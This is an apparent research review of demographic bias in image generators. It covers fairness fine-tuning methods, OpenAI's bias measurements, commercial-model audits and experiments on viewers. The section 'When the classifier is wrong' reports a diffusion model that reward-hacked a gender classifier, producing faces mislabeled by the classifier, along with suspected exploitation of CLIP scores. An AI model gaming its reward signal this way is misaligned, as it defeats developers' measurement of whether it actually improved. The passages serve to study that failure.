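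To see where the 86 percent comes from, start with the chance that one particular race is missing from 16 images, which is 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8 percent. For five races, this adds up to 14.1 percent. That sum counts a batch twice if two races are missing, so one adds back 0.6¹⁶ for each of the 10 possible pairs, or 0.3 percent in total. The corrections for three or four missing races are negligible:

1 − 5(0.8)¹⁶ + 10(0.6)¹⁶ − 10(0.4)¹⁶ + 5(0.2)¹⁶ ≈ 0.86

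Most of the gap between 19 and 86 percent must come from large differences in the racial mix from one occupation to the next, rather than from the imbalance that remains in the totals. If the tuned model drew people for every occupation in its overall proportions, about 65 percent of batches would contain all five races, but only 19 percent do. The batch is what matters to someone who asks for pictures of an underwriter, and the average batch contained 3.7 races, compared with 3.3 before training and 3.6 with the count-based method. MultiMaxPO is hardly better than counting on this measure, even though its objective is to cover every category in a small set.

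MultiMaxPO also helps less when prompts are worded differently from those used in training. It raised the FairFace score by 0.28 in the main test, which used nearly the same phrasing as the training prompts, but by only about 0.11 with other phrasings, such as "a portrait of a" followed by the occupation. Similarly, Shen's method reduced the racial gap to 0.09 on standard prompts about occupations, but only to 0.30 on freely worded ones.

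In an experiment with the image model FLUX.1-dev, training on the neutral prompts seems to have taught the model something closer to "draw more men" than "draw an even mix". Before training, FLUX drew 91 percent women for a sample of the neutral prompts but 65 percent men for the occupations. Training on the neutral prompts therefore rewarded pictures of men. On the occupations, the count-based method then raised the share of men to 71 percent, and MultiMaxPO left it at 65. The reward would have favored women for a prompt that already drew mostly men, but the training included no such prompts. When the team trained on other occupations instead, MultiMaxPO raised the Fairness Score for gender from 0.71 to 0.80.

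### When the classifier is wrong

A model rewarded by a classifier can learn to change the classifier's labels without changing what people see. Shen's team found this when it tuned the U-Net, the network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that removes noise. The model got better at producing faces that the classifier labeled as one gender but that looked like the other to a person. Skin texture also got worse. The team recommends tuning the text encoder instead, which reduced the gender gap almost as much. Fair-GRPO and MultiMaxPO both tune the network that removes noise.

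Chen's team reports that Fair-GRPO avoided reward hacking, citing an MGBI score that rose with the reward during training. But the same classifiers compute both numbers, so a model that exploited their mistakes would raise both. The classifiers were fairly accurate on 518 generated images that people had labeled, with 98 percent correct for gender, 95 for age and 92 for race. Those images came from untuned models, though, which had not been trained against the classifiers and so had not learned to exploit their mistakes.

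MultiMaxPO has better evidence, since two outside models, FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL, also show the gain. Their scores also suggest where reward hacking might begin. When the team increased k from 5 to 13, CLIP's score rose from 0.66 to 0.70, while FairFace's fell from 0.77 to 0.76 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 0.64 to 0.63. The extra reward seems to have come from exploiting CLIP's scoring, and the team used k = 5.

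CLIP is also inaccurate for some categories. It labeled 212 of 500 photographs of white people as Latino. The three labelers often disagreed about the generated images too. All three agreed on only 14 to 26 percent of the people whom FairFace labeled Indian or Latino. Even so, among images on which all three agree, the score rises from 0.28 before training to 0.40 with counting and 0.70 with MultiMaxPO. Errors by a single labeler therefore can't explain the improvement. All three could still make the same errors, and Onoda's team left human evaluation to future work.

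### People and prompts outside the training

All three methods balance only the categories their classifiers have, and treat gender as male or female. Shen's team put white, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one group with a target of 25 percent, so a model could meet the target without drawing anyone Middle Eastern or Latino. Chen's team merged Middle Eastern and Latino people into "Others" because its annotators and classifiers had trouble telling them apart. Onoda's team left out Middle Eastern people.

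A group missing from the list of categories could become even rarer, because MultiMaxPO rewards the clearest example of each listed category. A face that could belong to several groups scores low in all of them. The descriptions that define "Black" for CLIP include "a portrait of a dark-skinned Black person", so a light-skinned Black person may score lower. The method could even out the number of people of each race but make people of the same race look more alike. The experiments don't measure variety within a category.

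Only Shen's team has properly tested pictures of several people. It trained on single faces and then asked for two or three people with the same occupation. With three people, the gender gap over all the faces fell from 0.42 to 0.16 and the racial gap from 0.44 to 0.19. Chen's team used one person per picture so that errors in composing a scene wouldn't be confused with demographic bias. It expects group scenes to be harder to train on, because a single reward for the whole picture doesn't show which person's appearance affected it. Neither team tested scenes in which people have different roles, such as a doctor with a nurse, where a model could balance the faces overall and still make every doctor a man.

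Historical prompts are the most serious gap, given what happened with Gemini. Onoda's team says that equal shares don't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group, but neither it nor Chen's team tested any such prompts. The closest check by Onoda's team used 80 prompts for things like landscapes and food, and found that training didn't add people to the images. The FLUX experiment gives some reason to worry, because a change learned from one kind of prompt carried over to another. A developer could limit the damage by switching off the small set of added weights in which both teams store what the model learns. But the system would first have to recognize that a prompt like "a German soldier in 1943" calls for switching them off, and Gemini failed to recognize prompts of that kind.

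The developer also sets the target, and both newer methods used equal shares in their experiments on people. Fair-GRPO has a formula for other targets, log(N·p_k / N_k), where p_k is the desired share, but Chen's team didn't report testing it. In MultiMaxPO, a developer can give some categories more weight, but the weights don't translate directly into shares. With two categories weighted 3 to 1, the ideal mix is 75:25 when k = 2 but only about 57:43 when k = 5. Of the three methods, only Shen's has been demonstrated with an uneven target for people, and only for age.

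## OpenAI's stated goals and what commercial models produce

Researchers could test Fair-GRPO and MultiMaxPO on models such as Stable Diffusion because anyone can download and retrain them. Only the developer can retrain a closed commercial model, and outsiders seldom learn how. OpenAI was fairly open in March 2025, when it built an image generator into GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It published a goal for how people should appear in the images, along with measurements of how they did appear. Its system cards for two later versions contain no such measurements, so judging newer models depends largely on outside tests, which often conflict.

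### A range with no correct balance

When a prompt leaves someone's appearance open, OpenAI wants the model to choose details that fit the context and to show "a relevant range of possibilities", not only the most common group. The 2025 addendum adds that no single balance of gender or race is correct. Users who want something else can specify it in the prompt or change their personalization settings.

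Almost any mix would meet a goal this loose, but the measurements are stricter. OpenAI tracks its progress on gender with two numbers that both go up with variety, whatever the context. One, normalized entropy, favors equal shares, so going from 60 percent men to 50 would count as progress even for a job in which 60 percent of the workers are men. OpenAI doesn't expect to reach the maximum.

OpenAI compared the new generator with DALL·E 3, using prompts for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and prompts for a group, such as three construction workers. OpenAI generated 20 results for each prompt and measured the apparent gender, race and skin tone of the people in them. The table combines some of OpenAI's racial categories.

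| | DALL·E 3, one person | GPT-4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (%) | 86 | 79 | 61 | 56 |
| Prompts that gave both genders (%) | 35 | 46 | 95 | 100 |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| White (%) | 90 | 67 | 81 | 64 |
| Black (%) | 0 | 19 | 3 | 21 |
| East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian (%) | 7 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Latino or Middle Eastern (%) | 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
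| Prompts that gave more than one race (%) | 52 | 85 | 80 | 100 |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o did better on both of OpenAI's measures throughout. OpenAI acknowledges that the images still skew toward men, and it planned to add more diverse examples to post-training.

### Twenty pictures of one gender

OpenAI's "frequency of heterogeneous outputs" is the share of prompts whose 20 results include at least two genders, or at least two races. For gender in pictures of one person, GPT-4o scored 46 percent, which means the other 54 percent of prompts gave the same gender all 20 times. With DALL·E 3, 65 percent of prompts gave the same gender every time.

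This test is lenient, because 19 men and one woman pass just as ten of each would. Even a prompt that yields a woman in 3.4 percent of pictures has a 50 percent chance of passing, since 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. Someone who makes four pictures with that prompt has an 87 percent chance of seeing only men.

Labeling errors can also help a prompt pass, especially for race, which is harder to label than gender. If a prompt produced only white people and the labeler mislabeled 5 percent of faces, the prompt would still have a 64 percent chance of passing. OpenAI doesn't report how accurate its labels were or how many prompts it used.

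The overall figure of 79 percent men understates the gender skew. If every prompt had produced men 79 percent of the time, fewer than 1 percent of prompts would have given 20 men in a row, and about 99 percent would have passed. Only 46 percent passed, so many prompts must have produced almost entirely one gender.

The reported entropy of 0.27 fits this. It is far below the 0.74 that a pooled 79:21 split would give, apparently because OpenAI calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results.

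If OpenAI did average, its figures also show that some prompts produced mostly women and others mostly men. With two categories, entropy is always at least twice the share of the rarer one, so an average entropy of 0.27 means that the rarer gender's share averaged at most 13.5 percent. Women made up 21 percent of all the people shown, so they cannot have been the rarer gender for every prompt.

For example, suppose out of 100 prompts, 40 give only men, 14 give only women, and 46 give 17 men and 3 women. Women then make up 21 percent of the total, 46 percent of the prompts pass, and the average entropy is about 0.28, all very close to what OpenAI reported. OpenAI didn't publish results for individual prompts, so nobody outside the company can check whether the prompts that gave women were for jobs like nursing. Girrbach and colleagues' results for open models suggest they probably were.

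Groups were far more balanced, with a gender entropy of 0.95, which corresponds to a split of about 63:37 for a typical prompt. One likely reason is that the model draws all three construction workers in the same picture and can make one of them a woman, but draws each picture of a single doctor without access to the other 19. The group prompts may also have described different kinds of people, so the comparison isn't exact.

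### Fewer white people and fewer Asian people

In pictures of one person, the white share fell from 90 percent with DALL·E 3 to 67 percent with GPT-4o, while the Black share rose from 0 to 19 percent. OpenAI describes a noticeably broader variety of people, and the rise in entropy supports this. But the East Asian share fell from 7 to 2 percent. The combined share of the East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian categories fell from 7 to 4 percent in pictures of one person and from 13 to 7 percent in pictures of groups. About half of the world's population lives in those parts of Asia. Entropy can rise while an already rare group becomes rarer, so it needs to be read alongside the shares.

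The skin tone results have a similar gap. OpenAI classified skin tones as light, medium, dark or very dark. In pictures of one person, the light share fell from 90 to 59 percent and the dark share rose from 0 to 12 percent. The very dark share was 0 percent for both models, in pictures of groups as well.

Race seems to depend on the prompt less than gender does. Pooling all of GPT-4o's pictures of single people gives a racial entropy of about 0.53, compared with the reported 0.36. The gap for gender is much wider, at 0.74 compared with 0.27. This suggests that the model drew mostly white people for most prompts but switched between men and women depending on the prompt. A fixed-size correction might therefore work better for race than for gender, where it would help with some prompts and make others worse.

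### The Founding Fathers test

After Gemini's pictures of German soldiers in 2024, more variety alone could no longer count as success. OpenAI ran a second test with prompts that already imply who should appear, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". The people in the pictures matched expectations 92 percent of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI says GPT-4o "saturates" the test, meaning it is now too easy to show much further improvement.

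Using both tests is a good idea because each catches a failure the other misses. A model that varied everyone regardless of the prompt would do badly on the Founding Fathers prompt, while a model that never varied anyone would have an entropy of 0 for "a doctor". Google would have needed something like this pair of tests to catch Gemini's problem before release without giving up its goal.

The historical half is weaker because OpenAI included only cases in which everyone should look alike, so it can't show how a model handles a partly mixed group, such as the US Senate of the 1870s. DALL·E 3 did much worse in the study by Wan and colleagues, which included events with mixed participants but also scored the pictures differently.

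The test also excludes prompts that specify race or gender. OpenAI wants the model to follow these prompts even when the result is historically inaccurate. That seems right, since someone designing a poster for a play may want a Founding Father who looks like the actor.

### What the 2026 system cards test

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would use entropy and the frequency of heterogeneous outputs as key metrics for progress on gender. Its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and 2.5 (September 2026) don't include either metric. They also contain no breakdown by gender, race or skin tone, and no test of historical accuracy. OpenAI may well have run such tests without publishing them, but readers can't tell whether the 79 percent figure has gone up or down.

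The cards cover safety in some detail. For version 2.5, OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and recorded whether the system made a safe picture, blocked an unsafe one, or let an unsafe one through. The categories include sexual content, violence, extremism, self-harm and hate.

Hate is the category closest to representation, because it can cover a degrading picture of a group. The larger of the two 2.5 models produced a safe picture for 87.7 percent of the hate prompts, up from 82.7 percent for version 2.0. For 0.36 percent of the prompts, an unsafe picture passed the filters, the same share as for version 2.0. But the test and the filters both assess one picture at a time, so demographic skew across pictures can't affect the score.

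The 2.5 card is more statistically careful than the bias section of the 2025 addendum. For the card, OpenAI ran the same prompts on the old and new models, marked which differences were statistically significant, and warned that its automatic labels may contain errors. If OpenAI ran its 2025 bias prompts on each new version in the same way, the public could track how bias changes.

Version 2.6 followed on November 4, 2026. According to OpenAI's index of system cards, *Deployment safety*, the card for 2.6 covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and the marking of images' origin. The safety evaluations could include demographic tests, though those in the previous two cards did not.

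The missing data matters more because people make so many images. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If only one in a hundred shows a person whose gender the user didn't specify, the model sets a person's gender 40 million times a week.

### Thirteen models and 75 jobs

Contreras tested 13 commercial models in July and August 2025 with 75 prompts, each describing someone at work. The job was stereotypically male in 25 prompts, stereotypically female in 25, and neither in 25. Each model made one picture per prompt. Amazon's two models refused ten requests between them, which left 965 pictures.

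An automatic judge labeled each picture by whether it showed a man. One person checked 140 of the pictures and agreed with 135 of the labels. For comparison, Contreras used four language models to look up the share of men in each job and took the median of the results.

| Share of men (%) | Male jobs | Neutral jobs | Female jobs | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81 | 50 | 17 | – |
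| Average of the 13 models | 93 | 68 | 23 | 61 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96 | 88 | 16 | 67 |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96 | 44 | 16 | 52 |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96 | 40 | 4 | 47 |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64 | 44 | 38 | 49 |

Gen-4 drew men for 24 of the 25 male jobs and for only one of the 25 female jobs, the widest gap of any model in the study. These two skews nearly cancel out, so Gen-4 looks well balanced in the last column alone. GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4 have identical figures for male jobs and for female jobs. They differ only on the neutral jobs, where GPT Image 1 drew 22 men and Imagen 4 drew 11.

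Contreras concludes that the models amplify job stereotypes, but the paper's averages look more like a general tilt toward men than an exaggeration of every stereotype. The models did exaggerate the stereotype for male jobs, where men's share of the pictures was 12 percentage points above their share of the US workforce. For female jobs, Contreras describes men as underrepresented by 5.6 points, but the averages show them overrepresented, at 22.5 percent of the pictures compared with 17.0 percent of the workforce. The surplus of men was largest in neutral jobs, at more than 18 points.

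Contreras also reports a strong correlation, 0.87, between the share of men in a job and the share of men in its pictures. Most of this correlation comes from differences between the three groups of jobs. Within each group it is only 0.39 to 0.55, so the models seem to follow the broad idea of a man's or a woman's job more closely than the actual figures. Some of the drop is expected, though, because jobs within a group differ less from one another.

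Nova Canvas had the best fairness score, which Contreras takes as evidence that developers can avoid severe skew. It was the only model without a statistically significant difference between male and female jobs. The gap was still 26 points, and a test with about 25 pictures in each group can easily miss a real difference.

Refusals can also make a model's results look more balanced. Amazon's older model, Titan, refused to draw nine of the 25 male jobs, mostly ones involving authority, and drew men for 75 percent of the rest. If it had drawn men for all nine, the share would have been 84 percent.

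One picture per prompt is enough to compare averages over many jobs, but it can't show whether a model that drew a male plumber would draw a woman if given the same prompt again, which OpenAI's frequency of heterogeneous outputs measures. Other researchers also can't repeat the test exactly, because Contreras kept most of the prompts private so that developers couldn't train on them. Contreras works for Aymara, the company whose software wrote the prompts and judged the pictures, and so has an interest in showing that the software is useful. The software's agreement with the human checker suggests that at least its labels are sound.

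### Four ways to ask for a person

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran each of four prompts 400 times per model. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". The models were OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, in the versions available in late January 2026. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labeled the apparent gender, race and age of the person in each of the 3,200 pictures.

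| Men (%) | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| "an individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 70.6 | 6.3 |

The two models have opposite defaults, so the pooled figure of 61.5 percent women describes neither. GPT Image 1.5's results also depend heavily on wording that most people would treat as interchangeable. Its pictures skew toward women when the prompt says "someone" but include almost no women when it says "a human being."

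The two models gave similar results for race, with DeepFace labeling 96.9 percent of the people in GPT Image 1.5's pictures and 95.9 percent of those in Gemini's as white. It labeled no one as Black or Asian in 1,600 pictures from Gemini, so the true rate at which it would apply each label is probably below one in 500. In GPT Image 1.5's pictures, it labeled 38 people as Black, 6 as Asian and none as Middle Eastern. The people also looked young, with an average apparent age of 32 for GPT Image 1.5 and 26 or 27 for Gemini.

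These race results would be unfair by nearly any standard, unless one rejects correction altogether. Neither the world's population nor that of the United States is close to 96 percent white, and an equal share for each of the study's five racial groups would be 20 percent.

The exact percentages are less certain, because the skin tone measurements fit the race labels poorly. Balestri corrected each picture for lighting and matched the color of the facial skin to the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). GPT Image 1.5 averaged about 3.5 and Gemini between 4.2 and 5.1, depending on the prompt. DeepFace labeled almost all the people in Gemini's pictures white, even though they were noticeably darker.

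Balestri suggests that makeup explains part of the difference, since Gemini drew mostly women and often gave them blush, which makes skin measure as darker. DeepFace may also have labeled some Latino or Middle Eastern faces as white. Such errors could mean that the true white share is somewhat lower than measured, but they would hardly explain the complete absence of Black and Asian people from Gemini's pictures.

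Every prompt included the word "photorealistic", which may also have affected the results. The study can't show what the models would draw without it. All the prompts were in English, so the results may not hold for prompts in Hindi or Arabic.

### Why the numbers disagree

Results for OpenAI's models differ widely from test to test. The first and third rows are OpenAI's own figures, and the second is from the pilot by Raza and colleagues.

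| Model | Prompts | Men (%) | White (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Single people, such as "a doctor" | 86 | 90 |
| DALL·E 3 | Five jobs | 36 | 4 |
| GPT-4o image generation | Single people, such as "a doctor" | 79 | 67 |
| GPT Image 1 | 75 jobs | 67 | Not measured |
| GPT Image 1.5 | Four phrases for a person | 71 | 97 |

The first two rows describe the same model, but one shows mostly white men and the other mostly women who aren't white. The choice of jobs explains some of the difference, since two of the pilot's five jobs were nurse and teacher, and image models tend to show people in those jobs as women. The pilot's samples were also small.

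None of this seems enough to explain the gap between 90 percent white and 4 percent. The two teams probably reached the model by different routes, and OpenAI's prompt rewriting may have worked differently on each. Raza's team used the service for developers. According to OpenAI's addendum, some prompts in its test never led to a call to DALL·E 3, which implies that a chat model handled the prompts first, as in ChatGPT. If rewriting often added specific races on one route and seldom did on the other, the same image model could produce both results. OpenAI may also have changed the rewriting instructions between the tests without announcing it.

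The last three rows should be compared with the same caution. They don't establish that the white share rose from 67 percent in March 2025 to 97 percent in January 2026, just after OpenAI had promised to improve, because OpenAI's prompts included jobs and moods, while Balestri's included neither. The labels also came from different systems with different lists of races, and Balestri used the model through Microsoft's cloud service instead of ChatGPT. Any of these differences could have a large effect, since replacing "a human being" with "someone" in the prompt changed the share of men by 72 points.

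To find out whether the models changed, someone would have to access both versions the same way, run the same prompts on them, and label the pictures with the same system. Outsiders can do this only while the old version is available, but OpenAI can do it at any time if it keeps its old models.

### One skew, several possible causes

An outsider sees only the prompt and the picture. A skew can come from the training pictures, their captions, the filters, the fine-tuning, the preference data, the system prompt or the rewriting of the user's words. Different combinations of these can produce the same percentages.

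Suppose an audit finds women in 21 percent of a model's pictures. The model may produce that share without any correction, or it may draw women only 5 percent of the time by default and reach 21 percent because a hidden step adds "woman" to 17 percent of the prompts (17 + 0.05 × 83 ≈ 21). To reach an even split, the developer would have to retrain the uncorrected model or build a rewriting step for it, but could fix the other model the same day by adding the word to more prompts.

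For this reason, the published explanations of these audits' results are mostly guesses. Balestri attributes GPT Image 1.5's switch to depicting women when the prompt uses "someone" to associations inside the model, but a rewriting step that expanded "someone" differently from "a human being" would look the same to an outside auditor. Contreras thinks rewritten prompts or filtered outputs most likely explain Nova Canvas's balance, but better training data would also fit the results.

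The two models in Balestri's study have opposite gender defaults and differ by 64 points. If an unequal supply of pictures on the internet alone determined the outcome, two large commercial models would probably lean the same way. The developers' choices therefore probably matter a great deal, whether in selecting the pictures or in a later step.

Developers can test the steps separately by switching off one at a time and rerunning the same prompts. OpenAI did something similar for DALL·E 3 in 2023, when it compared its tuned rewriting instructions with the untuned ones. The 2025 addendum has no such comparison for GPT-4o. It reports that the share of men fell from 86 to 79 percent between two products, but these differ in architecture, training and how ChatGPT passes on the request, and the addendum doesn't separate the three effects.

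## Experiments on people who see the images

Audits and training papers count who appears in pictures. To claim that a fairness method reduced harm, a developer also needs evidence about the people who see the pictures. The method has to change the pictures that users actually get, and people have to see those pictures and change their beliefs or decisions as a result. That change also has to last and matter to someone.

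Most experiments on viewers show participants the pictures directly and test only whether their beliefs or decisions change. They give fairly good evidence that skewed pictures can briefly shift some judgments. The evidence that balanced pictures help is weaker, and none of these experiments measures how changing a real product affects its users.

### Six pictures and a percentage

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, Nouar AlDahoul, Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki built a fairness method and tested its pictures on people. The method, SDXL-Inc, adds twelve sets of fine-tuned weights to Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), one for each combination of six races and two genders. It picks a set at random for each picture, so the choice happens outside the image model, as it did with the words OpenAI added to prompts. For the prompt "a photo of a person", 47 percent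 of SDXL's pictures showed white people and 3 percent showed Asian people. SDXL-Inc's pictures showed all six races about equally often.

The team then ran four preregistered experiments online with US residents whose first language is English. Each participant looked at six pictures, described the person in each, and estimated a percentage.

| Percentage to estimate | Skewed set | Varied set |
|---|---|---|
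| US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are white | Six white people | One person of each race |
| US accountants, math scientists or tailors who are men | Six men | Three men and three women |
| Middle Eastern men who have beards | Six men with beards | Men with varying facial hair |
| Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings | Six women with covered heads | Three with covered heads, three without |

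The varied sets in the last two rows came from another version of SDXL, which the team had trained on photographs to make people of the same race look less alike. Each participant saw one kind of set, chosen at random, with a note attributing the pictures to either AI or an artist. The team calculated that it needed 135 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. Another 135 people answered each question without seeing any pictures.

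People who saw the varied sets gave less stereotypical estimates on all four questions than people who saw no pictures. The skewed sets made estimates more stereotypical on three questions but had no significant effect on the estimated share of white people. The preprint marks which differences are significant, but its text doesn't give their size in percentage points, so it's hard to judge how much they matter.

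The note saying who made the pictures had no significant effect. This weakens the hope that an "AI-generated" label will protect viewers. But an artist's picture is no better evidence than an AI's of who works as a chef, and the experiment didn't compare either with a photograph.

The sets in the race experiment also differed from what the two models usually produce. SDXL drew white people in 61 percent of its pictures of chefs, so only about 5 percent of sets of six would be all white. It drew women in 18 of 10,000 such pictures, but half of the people in the skewed set were women. SDXL-Inc chooses races at random, so only about 1.5 percent of its sets of six would have exactly one person of each race. The gender experiment was more realistic, since by the same calculation 56 percent of SDXL's sets of accountants and 97 percent of its sets of tailors would be all men.

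A less stereotypical estimate isn't always more accurate. Women are more than half of US accountants, so a lower estimate for men is probably closer to the truth. But someone who saw one white chef in six and concluded that a sixth of American chefs are white would have an estimate that is far too low. People seem to have treated the pictures as evidence about the workforce, so a model that shows each group equally often could mislead them too.

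The participants had also just recorded the apparent race of six chefs when they were asked about white chefs. The experiment shows that people use what they have just seen to answer a question about it, but it doesn't show whether they would think differently about chefs a week later. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) extends the question to popular media, with three preregistered experiments on 1,800 people.

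### Choosing a financial manager

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured a choice instead of an estimate. They asked Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44 percent of these jobs.

The experiment had 100 participants, apparently 50 in each of two groups. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people, matched for age and attractiveness, and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then viewed Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, knowing that the images were AI-generated. The other group viewed fractals, which are abstract patterns. Everyone then did another 100 trials.

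| Person chosen (%) | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 27.3 |
| White woman | 14.9 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Asian man | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Asian woman | 20.2 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| Black man | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Black woman | 11.1 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

The share of choices that went to white men rose by 5.8 points after the AI pictures and fell by 1.1 after the fractals, a difference of about 7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points, so the true effect could be trivial or quite large. The difference is 0.46 standard deviations, close to what researchers call a medium effect. More than half of the increase came from a drop in choices of Asian women. Choices of Black women rose by 2.5 points after the fractals, which gives some idea of how much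 choices change without any relevant pictures. Glickman and Sharot found the same result in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

The researchers acknowledge that the question has no definite right answer, but argue from employment data that the answer shouldn't be a white man. Some participants may also have taken "most likely to be a financial manager" to mean "most like the financial managers you just saw". If so, they learned something about the experiment rather than about the job. The result would still be a concern for a recruiter who has just seen a slide full of such pictures.

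This experiment supports the worry about skewed pictures but doesn't test the remedy, because nobody in it saw a balanced set. Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggests that algorithms can improve people's judgments as well as bias them. People estimated the share of dots on a screen that were moving right, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. A biased algorithm made their own estimates more biased, and they underestimated how much it had affected them.

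Labels did matter in a third experiment, in which people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. A biased algorithm influenced them more when they knew its answers came from AI than when they believed they came from another person. AlDahoul's team found no such difference, perhaps because people consider the source when they take advice but are influenced by pictures regardless of the source.

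### Three days after an image search

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues studied Google searches instead of AI images. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, 423 of whom finished the task, and randomly assigned them to groups. One group searched Google Images for pictures of 22 occupations, another searched Google News for text about them, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants uploaded a description of each item they looked up, then rated an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

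On average, the image group's ratings were 0.06 further from the neutral midpoint than those of either other group. If one reads the scale as shares of men and women, that is like moving from a 70:30 split to 73:27. Some shifts were larger. For example, the text group rated "model" at −0.32, while the image group rated it at −0.62.

Participants then took an implicit association test (IAT), which measures how much faster people sort words when, for example, "men" and "science" share a key. The image group associated men with science more strongly than the control group did, both on the first day and three days later. On the first day, however, the image group's association wasn't significantly stronger than the text group's. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive and put more weight on the ratings, partly because researchers disagree about how reliable the IAT is.

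This is good evidence that pictures convey gender more forcefully than text. It is weaker evidence about fairness methods, because everyone in the image group saw ordinary search results rather than a corrected set. An experiment in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022) comes closer to comparing the two. According to a summary by Sim, Brigham and colleagues, people who saw stereotypical search results for occupations favored men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotypical ones.

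### Balanced pictures and implicit bias

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether generated images affect implicit bias, and its results are the least encouraging for developers. In three studies with 1,881 people, participants tried out what they believed was a prototype image generator. They chose prompts from a menu, including twelve occupations such as physicist and nurse, and saw four SDXL pictures for each prompt. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed women. Participants then took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) that measured whether they associated brilliance more with men than with women.

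The table gives the average score in each group. Zero means no association, and higher scores mean a stronger link between men and brilliance.

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
| Four of four stereotypical | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of four stereotypical | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
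| Four of four against the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not increase the bias, and the data make a rise of more than about 0.16 standard deviations unlikely. Sim and colleagues suggest that brief exposure adds little to an association that people already hold strongly.

Pictures that reversed the stereotype, showing only female physicists and only male nurses, lowered the score by 0.29 standard deviations in the first study. In the second, people who saw these pictures scored lower than people who saw no pictures, though the difference was barely significant, and they did not score significantly lower than people who saw objects. The effect disappeared in the third study. Across the three studies, the average reduction relative to the objects-only group, weighted by sample size, was about 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error that just includes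 zero.

The even split is the most relevant condition because fairness methods usually aim for it, but it had no detectable effect in either study that tried it. Reversing every stereotype might do slightly more, but only 4 percent of participants in the third study chose that when asked which policy they preferred. Of the rest, 44 percent preferred pictures that match the real workforce, 32 percent preferred equal numbers, and 18 percent said it doesn't matter.

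These results don't contradict those of AlDahoul's team, because the two teams measured different things. Showing someone pictures of accountants can easily change their estimate of how many accountants are men. The link between men and brilliance is more general, and seeing a few dozen faces may not change it. People's stated beliefs about gender and brilliance also didn't change in any condition in the two studies that measured them.

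Participants who used image generators more often also scored higher on questionnaires about sexism, though the correlations in the second study were only about 0.13 to 0.21. This could be a sign of long-term harm from stereotypical pictures, or the most frequent users may have held more sexist views to begin with.

Experiments with generated text also have mixed results. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) report both amplification and reversal of stereotypical bias, based on four experiments in which 782 people, in total, took part and which used character descriptions written by GPT-3.5.

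### Which picture people keep

A user who gets several pictures usually picks one, and that choice determines what other people see. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, studied this step in five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. According to a summary of the paper, people were more likely to choose stereotypical pictures when more of the options were stereotypical, and offering fewer stereotypical pictures reduced biased choices and beliefs. Telling people about the stereotypes could lead them to correct their choices, but only when they considered the stereotype harmful.

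Part of this effect doesn't require anyone's beliefs to change. A person who picks at random from three stereotypical pictures and one other will pick a stereotypical one 75 percent of the time. Changing the mix of pictures is a more dependable way to benefit users than shifting their attitudes, and a developer can do it directly. Giving users a wider range to choose from will probably help published pictures show a wider range of people, even if users' attitudes stay the same.

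### The people in the pictures

The experiments focus more on biases viewers might hold than on how people are affected by seeing their own group in the pictures. AlDahoul's team suggests that stereotypical portrayals could damage self-esteem and the sense of belonging, but the four experiments measured neither.

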